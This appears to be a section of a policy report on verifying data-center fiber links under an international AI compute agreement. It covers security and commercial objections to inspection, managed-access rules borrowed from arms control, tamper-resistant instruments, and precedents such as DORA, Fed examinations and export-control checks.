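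*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI computing between rival states, points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software. Monitoring won't deter cheating if hosts can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and the agreement won't last if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. The draft recommends testing in advance to learn what ordinary faults look like, agreeing on an acceptable rate for them, and setting out increasingly thorough investigations to follow if that rate is exceeded.

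For fiber, responsibility could follow control over the likely cause:

| Event | Possible innocent cause | Who explains first | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on a dark strand | Technician tested the wrong port | Host | Ports and cords in that cabinet |
| New joint or length | Cable repair | Host | Splice case and a new trace |
| Digging near a conduit | Road or utility work | Host | Manholes and ground at that point |
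| Silent detector or tap | Failed part | Inspectorate, if the device's seal and power supply are intact | The device, in a laboratory |
| Hash with no matching data | Storage fault | Host | Neighboring records |

The host would have to explain most events because it controls the building, but it shouldn't have to prove why the inspectorate's own equipment broke. If neither side can find the cause, the inspectors should recount the affected fibers, as they would after finding a damaged seal. They should pay more attention to a pattern of unexplained faults than to any single fault, particularly if the faults cluster on the same cable or tend to happen just before a visit.

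## Security objections to inspection and managed access

After these checks, inspectors would have a nearly complete map of the example site's connections. They would know that all four cables pass through two manholes, which strands are lit, and where the nearest splices are. Even a host that obeyed every rule would have good reason to keep that map from a foreign government.

Inspection access that reassures one side can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats this as a general problem in arms control. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

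### Fibers as targets

In October 2013, documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying whole streams of data from fibers between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. According to *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a Washington Post account reprinted by The Tico Times, Google protected the data centers themselves with round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. Both companies had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their own use, and insiders thought these private networks were safe. An NSA sketch showed that Google removed the encryption where users' traffic entered its internal network.

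A host could conclude that a map of the fibers outside its walls is worth as much to a spy as a pass to the building. Encryption is the best answer to this objection, and Google was already hurrying to encrypt its links when the story appeared. Someone who taps an encrypted link can learn how much data it carries and when, but can't read the data. Inspectors can still count fibers without the keys. But encryption may not be enough, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, leaves open whether long-distance links can be secured against such attackers, even with several approved encryption devices in a row.

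Encryption also doesn't stop someone from cutting the cable. In June 2015, a vandal apparently entered a manhole in Alameda County, California, and cut three cables, disrupting phone, cable and internet service in Northern California. Vandals had cut cables in at least 10 Bay Area cities within a year and may have dressed as utility workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI investigating vandalism of Bay Area fiber-optic cables* (2015). The FBI didn't know whether the attacks were connected.

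The cuts in France in April 2022 look much more like a coordinated operation. Within about two hours, attackers cut major cables to the north, south and east of Paris, affecting around 10 companies. Data Center Dynamics reported that they removed sections of cable in some places and must have known exactly where the ducts ran. Vandals also damaged the long-distance network of SFR, a French carrier, at five points during the 2024 Olympics, according to ABC News' *Vandalism hits communication lines in France, but the Paris Olympics aren't affected* (2024).

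None of these attackers needed an inspector's report to find a cable. But a network can usually survive one cut by rerouting data, so an attacker who wants to isolate a site has to find every route, and the inspectors' notes would list them all. At the example site, two teams who knew about the two manholes could cut all four cables at once.

Suspicion alone could also damage an agreement. If someone cut a cable soon after an inspection, the host might blame the inspectors, who would find it hard to prove their innocence. *Iranian hacker group claims responsibility for Dallas internet outage* (Castillo, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of an outage that cut internet service to parts of Dallas for hours in September 2026. A hacking group linked to Iran claimed responsibility, while AT&T blamed cable thieves.

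Data centers have become military targets too. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran or the United States attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, and that Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike.

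A fiber map would add little to a drone attack, because a large AI data center has a fixed, known address. The map could be more useful after the attack. According to Goldman, these buildings are hard to protect against bombs, so operators rely on redundancy, and customers can usually get their data and computing power from another site when one fails. An enemy that knew which cables led to the backup site could cut those too.

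### What visitors could leave behind or carry out

Visitors could also hide surveillance equipment or replace ordinary parts with altered ones. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that a technician or tenant with regular access to a shared data center could do this. An inspector would spend less time in the building than a technician, but would have an official reason to bring in electronic equipment and use it next to the host's fibers. Some of that equipment, such as cameras and light detectors, would stay there for years.

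The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the parameters that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, calls them an AI company's "crown jewels". At 2.5 terabytes, the compressed weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model would fit on a pocket-sized drive. The entrance room doesn't hold the weights, and traffic between sites should be encrypted before it reaches that room. The risk grows as inspectors follow a fiber inward to a router in the data hall.

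According to another RAND report, insights into algorithms can leak through conversations or visible screens. Even a strict limit on outgoing data wouldn't protect them from an inspector who walked past an engineer's desk.

### How managed access works

Managed access means letting inspectors in under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access during challenge inspections in Part X of its Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Any member state can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

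The host has to allow as much access as it can, but it may protect national security and confidential information. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and choose the entrances the inspectors use. It can restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also use random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of items to examine within a building. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into a sensitive area.

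If the host covers something or keeps inspectors out, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or area has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use security as an excuse to hide a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods, gather only relevant facts and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant. Apparently no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so governments have practiced these rules in exercises but never used them in a real dispute.

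The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives nuclear inspectors broader access at short notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Under Article 7, a state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help someone make nuclear weapons. Managed access can't prevent inspectors from doing what they need to do to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can identify sensitive places in advance. The IAEA must also protect the state's confidential information and let the state respond to questions, according to the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020).

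The United States accepted the protocol with an exemption for activities of direct national security significance. A similar exemption for AI could exclude many of the largest sites. For example, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion, and any of them might argue that a site with military customers qualifies for the exemption. Managed access to the fiber rooms would be a better compromise than a blanket exemption.

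Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol start too slowly to catch a fiber link that the host can disconnect in a minute. In a challenge inspection of a declared chemical site, inspectors might not enter until 39 hours after the host learned they were coming: 12 hours' notice, up to 24 hours to reach the site's perimeter and up to three for a briefing. The Additional Protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two if the inspectors are already at the site for another inspection. Chemical inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site but can't search people, so an employee could walk out with a bag of transceivers. A fiber inspection would therefore depend on seals and light detectors to preserve the evidence until the inspectors got in.

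### Fitting the rules to a fiber inspection

The detailed map could stay at the site to reduce the risk of interception and sabotage. Paragraph 8 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as the agency can examine it again there. Fiber inspectors could similarly leave their photographs, drawings and OTDR traces in a safe sealed by both sides. They would take away only their findings and a hash of each file to detect later changes. If the host lost the files, the inspectors would have to count again.

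Someone who broke into the inspectorate's headquarters would then learn that the example site has 12 conduits and four cables, but not where they run. Headquarters would still need to match the two ends of each link between declared sites, but it could do that with random code numbers. Inspectors would remember some of what they saw, so the inspectorate could send different people to different sites so that no one person learns the layout of a whole network.

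The choice of inspectors also matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from challenge inspection teams. A similar rule in an agreement between the United States and China would reduce the risk of spying, but both governments might distrust results produced only by inspectors from other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead supports independent verification by both powers, and acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. As a compromise, a neutral team could handle the detailed fiber map, and American and Chinese experts could question its findings.

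The host could prevent inspectors from planting devices by doing all the handling. Part X allows the inspected state to perform particular activities itself. An inspector would choose a port and watch the host's technician unplug the cord, clean the connector and attach the instrument. Guards could search the inspectors on the way in and out, and nobody would need to bring a phone. This would slow the work. If it doubled the 53 hours a full check of the example site takes, a team of two would need about 13 working days.

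The host can best protect weights and research ideas by controlling the route inspectors take. A door from outside directly into the entrance room would keep them away from offices and data halls. When inspectors had to follow a fiber to a router, the host could turn off nearby screens, cover the neighboring racks and send employees out of the room. Inspectors would need to see 16 transceivers at the example site, and the host could make this easier by putting them all in one room.

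### Instruments that neither side trusts

A spectrum analyzer could contain a hidden recorder, and a light detector could be programmed to report "dark" whenever the host sent it a secret signal. Arms control specialists call the host's check for spying "certification" and the inspectors' check for false results "authentication." The side that handles the instrument last has the best chance to alter it, so neither side will want the other to have it unsupervised.

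They can deal with this by choosing at random from duplicates. Suppose they buy 11 identical instruments and draw lots to decide which one goes into use, which five the host takes apart and which five the inspectorate takes apart. A side that secretly altered one before the draw would have a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of getting it into use. Altering two would double the chance that an altered one went into use, but the other would then have a 50% chance of going to the opposing side, so the chance of succeeding unnoticed would still be about 9%. With three, it would fall to about 6%.

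The calculation assumes that engineers can recognize an alteration when they see one, which is doubtful for a complex chip. Simple instruments, such as a photodiode with a needle on a dial, are therefore better. They may be less convenient than a modern analyzer, but they have fewer places to hide an alteration.

Between visits, the chosen instrument could stay at the site in a cabinet with a seal from each side, so that neither could open it unnoticed. A recorder hidden in the instrument would be of little use to the inspectors' government if the instrument never left the building and could not transmit. Before each use, the inspectors could test it on a lit fiber, a dark one and a coil of known length. When it wore out, the host could destroy it in front of the inspectors.

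An instrument can also be designed to report only a small part of what it measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen AI chips, so that an auditor learns only whether each chip is in use. Similarly, a fiber instrument could report only whether a strand is dark, or whether a new OTDR trace matches the old one. The host would still need a way to investigate a false alarm, perhaps by letting the two sides view the relevant part of the trace together.

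The INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated a class of U.S. and Soviet missiles, is a useful precedent. It banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar-looking stage. American inspectors stationed permanently outside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk could X-ray missile canisters leaving it, but only to make sure they didn't contain SS-20s. Soviet inspectors had a matching post at a factory in Utah.

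Inspectors can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers if they can keep changing the question. Suppose an OTDR showed only whether a fiber was longer than a distance the inspectors chose. They could halve the range of possible lengths with each test, so ten tests would locate the end of a fiber up to 100 kilometers long to within about 100 meters. The two sides should therefore fix the questions before the visit and limit how often inspectors can repeat them.

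### What the host can cover

New START, the U.S.-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shapes. A similar arrangement would work in a fiber room, where the host could cover the names on port labels but leave the ports visible.

| Check | What the host can hide | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| Conduits and manholes | Drawings of the route beyond the site | Both ends of every conduit and every cable inside |
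| Fiber count | Names of customers and carriers | Every ribbon, cut end and port |
| Line terminals | Settings and unrelated equipment | Every transmitter that can reach an outside fiber, with its model number |
| Channel count | Data and exact wavelengths | Number and width of the channels |
| OTDR test | The trace | Whether the length and joints have changed |
| Destination | The street route | Which site or network is at the other end |
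| Power and water openings, roof | Details of unrelated equipment | Every cable and antenna, and where each cable ends |

Covering equipment is acceptable if the inspectors can account for every fiber that goes under the cover. If a covered rack has 24 fibers going in and the same 24 coming out, the inspectors may not need to know what is in the rack. They need to see its back, its underside and the floor below, because a 25th fiber could leave through any of them. The rack could also contain a transmitter that adds channels to one of the 24, so the inspectors should measure the light in the fibers on the outer side. Inspectors might be able to confirm from the doorway that a storeroom is empty, but they could not confirm from there that a strand behind a panel leads nowhere.

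Random selective access also has limited use. If a campus had 15 buildings and inspectors could choose five, they would have only a one in three chance of entering the one with a hidden link. At the example site, checking a random 10% of strands would find an undeclared pair only 19% of the time. The host could reasonably limit OTDR tests to a random sample, but the inspectors would need to look at every port.

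The destination of each lit fiber is the hardest thing to keep secret, because an agreement that applies one cap to linked sites has to identify the links. Inspectors don't need to learn the route if both ends are at declared sites and there are no amplifiers between them, because they can test the fiber from both ends. On an amplified route, the host would have to either accept a less certain finding or show inspectors the amplifier sites, which are good places to intercept or cut the fiber.

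### Security rules that could also help inspectors

The host's own security rules may already require some of what inspectors want. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest in RAND's 2024 scheme, describes protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would put computers with direct access to the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything over the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might make training across distant sites infeasible.

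A bandwidth limit that protected the weights could be far stricter than one designed to prevent joint training. At about 0.6 megabits per second, sending out the 2.5 terabytes of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take a year. Two sites would need nearly 160,000 times as much bandwidth to train that model with the 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo. An inspector who could confirm that such a limit covered every exit could rule out training over the fibers without knowing where they led.

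But a site that serves the public couldn't operate under this limit. The example site would need about 300 gigabits per second for text alone. The draft is meant mainly for companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research, and the network it describes has no outside connection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for serving models, with "data diodes" that let data travel in only one direction. An inspector could probably check a diode by confirming that one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. Sites exchanging updates need traffic in both directions, so inspectors would have to look for a second diode pointing the other way. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for general use.

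Even at a site that met the SL5 standard, inspectors couldn't rely on the host's security alone. An owner that controls the bandwidth limit could raise it after a visit. The draft standard also allows encrypted links between facilities on the wider SL5 network outside the enclaves, and each company decides which models are sensitive enough to need an enclave. A company could therefore train any model it hadn't classed as sensitive across those links without breaking the standard.

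Drives that leave the site create another gap in inspection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could do one kind of distributed training by exchanging updates on physical media once a day. Inspectors at the gate would see encrypted drives leaving with the approval of the host's security team, but could not tell whether they held training updates. An agreement would need to limit the number of drives or provide a way to check their contents without revealing them.

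Under the standard, a foreign inspector would also count as a potential threat. Only people with the highest of its five internal clearances could enter the protected areas without an escort. An architect could reduce the conflict between security and inspection by placing the splices and patch panels on the outer side of the encryption devices, in a separate room with its own outside door. Inspectors could count the fibers there without entering the most sensitive part of the building, though they would still need some access farther inside to check for a path around the encryption devices.

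Such changes are easiest to make before construction. Edouard Harris, co-author of a report on espionage against data centers, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that companies could end up with dozens of sites they can't upgrade to the necessary level of security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology released an initial draft of security recommendations for AI data centers in August 2026. Such recommendations could include a separate fiber room with its own entrance even without an international agreement, because the room would also keep repair crews and carriers' technicians away from the weights.

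## Commercial objections and the access regulators already have

A separate fiber room would ease some security objections, but the companies that use it would still have commercial objections about their customers, competitors and downtime. The host may also need several companies' consent before it can let an inspector in.

### Whose consent the host needs

In a colocation center, an AI developer may rent its halls from a building owner, lease fiber from a carrier, buy line terminals from an equipment supplier and sell some of its computing to cloud customers. Inspection could harm the commercial interests of all five parties. On a private campus, one company may own the building, the fiber and the chips.

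The building owner controls the manholes, the entrance room and the meet-me room, and must consider its other tenants. Segra's *2026 Data Center Facility Principles of Behavior and Safety Regulations* (2026), one operator's house rules, forbids customers from putting any other customer's ability to do business at risk. A tenant that brought in inspectors could break that rule if one of them unplugged the wrong cord. Competitors who learned about the owner's empty conduits would also get a hint of its expansion plans.

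The AI developer would mainly reveal its network design. A rival that knew the size of the model and the capacity of the link between two sites could guess whether the developer had made low-communication training work.

Cloud customers care about uptime, and some don't want anyone to know which building holds their data. They gain nothing from the inspection, so they have little reason to agree to it.

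A carrier's circuit records show its routes, its spare capacity and the names of its other customers. If a carrier learned from an inspector's notes that it alone served a site's second entrance, it could charge the host more.

An equipment supplier would want to protect its software and prices, and it may also have obligations to a government. Nokia's *U.S. National Security Agreement and U.S. Carrier Compliance Standards* (2026) passes duties that Nokia accepted from the U.S. government on to Nokia's suppliers, and makes any breach a material breach of contract. The terms define "authorized personnel" as people who have met the requirements for handling protected information or for access to U.S. communications infrastructure. A technician working under terms like these might need American permission before opening a line terminal for a foreign inspector.

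Nokia's terms also suggest how a host could get everyone's consent. It could write the inspection duties into its lease, carrier contracts and purchase orders, so that each company had agreed before the first visit. This is easy for a new site, but at an existing one, the government that signed the agreement would probably have to pass a law overriding contracts that forbid access.

### What companies show visitors now

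Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom*, published in July 2026, describes a journalist's attempts to see inside data centers. Some companies refused. Others required visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement before entering the campus, and server halls were usually off-limits even then. Digital Realty, a large operator, allowed photographs of a test hall it had built partly for visitors and gave a tour of a nearby campus under construction.

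Companies can refuse a reporter without consequence, so a refusal is weak evidence of how they would treat an inspector with a legal right to enter. The building-site tour is more encouraging, because inspectors could see the conduits in open trenches during construction. Digital Realty also discussed its expansion plans, which could include 13 data centers on that campus. A company that tells the press how many buildings it wants may not mind much if an inspector counts its empty conduits, though it might still want to hide how soon it expects to fill them.

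Data centers admit ordinary visitors under rules that would suit an inspection. C Spire's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* (2025) requires visitors to show government identification, sign in and out, and wear a badge, and those without card access need an escort. But Segra asks for at least five days' notice before a customer's first visit, which would be far too long for an inspector trying to catch a hidden link.

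### The price of an interruption

Cankaya's figure for daily revenue is $100,000 per 256 GPUs, or about $39 million for the example site. It is based on the assumption that each group of 256 GPUs produces 50 billion tokens a day, sold at $2 per million. But the rate in the same research note, 385,000 tokens per second, comes to about 33 billion a day. At the same price, that is about $67,000 per group and $26 million for the site.

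Both figures assume that every chip is serving paying users around the clock. They also measure revenue instead of profit, and assume that every sale interrupted by an outage is lost, although a large company could send many of the affected users to another site. A complete outage would therefore cost the example site at most $1.1 million to $1.6 million an hour, and probably less.

Few inspection tests would cause one. Suppose inspectors test the eight lit pairs one at a time and need each out of service for half an hour. The tests would take four hours in total.

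| Activity | Effect on traffic | Possible loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and photographing | None, unless someone disturbs a cord | None |
| Testing the dark strands | None | None |
| Testing lit pairs in turn, at a site serving users | An eighth less capacity for four hours | Close to none if traffic switches to the other pairs |
| Testing lit pairs in turn, at a site training jointly with another | Up to an eighth slower for four hours | $540,000 to $810,000 |
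| Testing all lit pairs at once | No outside connection for half an hour | $540,000 to $810,000 |

A site that only serves text needs about 0.3 Tb/s, and would still have 11.2 Tb/s with one pair missing. A synchronous run that uses the whole link has no spare capacity. If the run slows by an eighth for four hours, the sites at both ends each lose half an hour of work. The loss in the table is based on what the chips could have earned from users.

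Testing therefore costs most at the sites inspectors most want to test. The host could avoid nearly all of this cost by pausing its run for maintenance during the test, provided the inspectors choose which pairs to test and the host doesn't learn their choice in advance.

The cost of accidents is harder to estimate. If one visit in 100 caused an hour's complete outage, the average cost would be $11,000 to $16,000 per visit, which is small for a site this size. A host would still worry about the rare outage, so an agreement might offer compensation for any that the inspectors cause. Having the host's technician handle the cords would reduce the risk but make it harder to determine who was to blame for an outage.

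### Federal Reserve examiners at Amazon

In April 2019, bank examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. The Federal Reserve's Richmond branch led the examination, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. A Risk.net article, *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, calls it the first formal examination of a cloud company. The Fed was interested because banks had started to keep their data there.

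Amazon kept tight control of the visit. An employee escorted the examiners, PYMNTS reports. They could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away (Singh 2019, *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway*). These details come from a Wall Street Journal story based on people familiar with the visit. Neither side seems to have disclosed the notice period or who paid.

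The examiners later asked for more documents. Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store and use the company's data, who would have access to it and for how long, according to Banking Dive. Those are reasonable questions, and an AI agreement should answer them before the first visit.

While the examiners were there, an intruder was stealing data on 106 million credit card applicants, which the bank Capital One stored in Amazon's cloud. The examiners didn't know, but it would be unfair to call this a failure because they were mainly looking at backup systems. Fiber inspectors could just as easily miss a hidden link if their instructions covered only declared links.

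The visit did not immediately make inspections routine. In November 2019, the Fed was still considering whether to begin examining companies that store data for banks, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs* (2019). The Risk.net article reports that the Fed later hired more staff for this work. A foreign inspector probably couldn't expect the same access, because the Fed had authority over Amazon's banking customers and was acting in Amazon's home country.

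### The EU's right to inspect cloud companies

European supervisors have much stronger rights on paper. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology companies that the EU's financial system depends on. One of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities leads the oversight of each company, with help from national regulators.

Under Article 39, inspectors can enter any of the company's business premises and examine the networks and devices it uses to serve financial firms. They can also seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. They must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when notice would make the inspection ineffective. Article 38 lets them take certified copies of records and ask for records of data traffic. The company pays for this through fees based on its revenue.

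A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with $300 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $8 million a day. The example site would lose that much in five to eight hours of complete outage, so the penalty alone might not persuade a company that expected an inspection to shut down its site. But as a last resort, regulators can also order banks to stop using the company, which is a stronger threat.

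The supervisors named the first 19 companies in November 2025. ICTTF's *DORA* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them, along with the colocation companies Equinix and Interxion (Digital Realty's European business) and the carriers Colt and Deutsche Telekom. One law therefore already applies to building owners, cloud companies and carriers, three of the parties whose consent a fiber inspection would need.

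There is no sign yet that supervisors have used the act to inspect a cloud company on site. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025) schedules their first full oversight cycle for 2026. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* reports that, as of July 2026, supervisors had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19.

Even a full DORA inspection would differ from a search for hidden fiber. The European Supervisory Authorities' *DORA guide on oversight activities* (2025) says that inspectors should learn a company's layout, equipment and procedures, which could include the cable entrances. But they judge how well the company manages risks to financial firms, and they would have no power to inspect a site that only trained AI models and did nothing for those firms. The inspectors also share their report with the company to check the facts. Their recommendations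 aren't binding, although they can publicly name a company that rejects one without a good explanation.

A surprise inspection might also be hard to keep secret, because many people would know about it in advance. Better Regulation's *Guideline 8* (2024) asks the lead supervisor to tell the regulators of the company's financial customers about an inspection at least three weeks ahead, or as early as possible if it is urgent.

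The rules for sites outside the EU are a better guide to what a foreign inspector could expect. At those sites, inspectors need the company's consent, and the local authorities must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Inspectors also have fewer powers abroad. They can enter a site and copy records, but the act doesn't let them seal anything or demand records of data traffic, which would both be particularly useful for checking fiber.

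Another EU rule, *Article 25h*, goes further and lets ESMA, the EU's markets authority, inspect clearing houses (firms that guarantee trades between banks) outside the EU. If necessary, its inspectors can arrive unannounced, as long as they have informed the local regulator. Clearing houses accept this because they want to do business with European banks.

### Telecom agreements, chip exports and audits

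The U.S. government already has access to telecommunications networks. A group of agencies led by the Justice Department, informally called "Team Telecom," reviews foreign ownership of telecommunications companies and often requires a security agreement as a condition of its approval.

These agreements typically let the government visit facilities and request records, according to *Companies Will Feel The Weight Of Team Telecom Oversight*, by the law firm Wiley. In 2003, for example, Global Crossing, a cable company that was coming under Singaporean ownership, signed an agreement that let officials visit its American network operations center with 30 minutes' notice. Wiley warns that a request for records can take weeks of work and that a visit can occupy key employees for several days.

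A foreign inspector shouldn't expect the same treatment. The U.S. government wants these agreements because it worries about foreign influence over American networks, and a company bound by one might need permission to show a foreign team its cables. The agreements are still good evidence that a network operator can handle an inspection on half an hour's notice.

Export controls can give one country's officials access to data centers in another. In 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department created a category for data centers in its Validated End User program. An approved site abroad can receive controlled AI chips without a separate license for each shipment, but its operator has to accept on-site reviews by American officials. Reviewers would mainly want to know where the chips are and who uses them, but they would also have good reason to ask about outside network connections, since someone in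 a restricted country could use the chips remotely. The U.S. government has changed its chip export policy several times since then, so the program is better evidence of what operators might accept than of how often reviews happen.

American officials also visit companies in China to check how they use American goods. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits, and there have been long delays. In October 2022, the Commerce Department announced that it would begin restricting exports to a company if the host government prevented a check for 60 days. Officials generally look at the goods and the related records, and each government seems to cover its own costs. This is probably the closest existing case of one power inspecting technology inside a rival, but fiber inspections would have to happen much sooner than 60 days after a request.

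Independent audits are the most routine form of access. Data center companies hire outside firms to check their security and backup systems against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The two sides agree on dates in advance, and customers can often read the results under a confidentiality agreement. DORA lets supervisors take such reports into account, and a foreign government could ask for them without sending inspectors. But the company has a large say in what the auditors examine, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires proof that a building has no undeclared cables. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for independent audits.

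Companies accept most of this access because they want something in return, such as banks as customers, a telecom license or chips. A government that wanted to inspect a rival's AI sites might have nothing similar to offer the companies that own them. The two governments could instead agree to inspect each other's sites, but each would then have to compel its own companies to cooperate.

### A ladder of access

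The table lists six kinds of access from least to most intrusive. The order and the entries on resistance are judgments, since no one has tried most of these kinds of access at an AI site.

| Access | What it adds | Who would resist most | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | Drawings, invoices and circuit records to compare with the declaration | Carriers and building owners, whose records name other customers | DORA information requests, commercial audits |
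| Escorted visual check | An independent count of conduits, cables, ports and transceivers | Building owners | The Fed's visit to Amazon |
| Testing idle fibers | Lengths and joints of the dark strands | Carriers that own the strands | Contractors' tests of new cable |
| Testing live fibers | Number of channels, and better evidence of where each pair leads | Cloud customers and AI developers | Carriers' own maintenance |
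| Permanent seals and monitors | Warning of changes between visits | AI developers and equipment suppliers | IAEA seals and cameras |
| Short-notice visits | A chance to catch links that the host connects only between visits | AI developers and their security staff | Global Crossing's 30 minutes, inspections of foreign clearing houses |

The financial and telecom precedents support little beyond the visual check. DORA's wording might be broad enough to cover tests on fibers, but no supervisor is known to have run one. DORA allows seals only for the duration of an inspection, so it is not a precedent for leaving them in place for years.

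Testing idle fibers should still be easy for the host to accept because it interrupts no traffic. If carriers object that the traces reveal their routes, an instrument that reports only whether a strand has changed would mostly resolve the problem. Testing live fibers takes more negotiation because the parties have to agree on the timing and on who pays if something goes wrong. A host might still prefer a half-hour test once a year to a camera that stays in its fiber room for ten years.

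A foreign inspector could probably get audit reports and some other records today, if the host saw an advantage in sharing them. An escorted visual check seems possible where the host wants something the inspector's government controls, such as chip exports. Live tests, permanent monitors and surprise visits would almost certainly need a binding agreement between governments.

The parties don't have to adopt the steps of the ladder in order. Short notice would improve even a simple visual check and would cost the host much less than a full set of monitors. At the example site, two inspectors arriving with two hours' notice could count the lit pairs and look at the 16 transceivers in about an hour, with an escort and without touching anything. A host that knew this could happen on any day would find it hard to run an undeclared link through its declared fiber room for months, though a visit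 this brief would miss a cable that bypassed the room.
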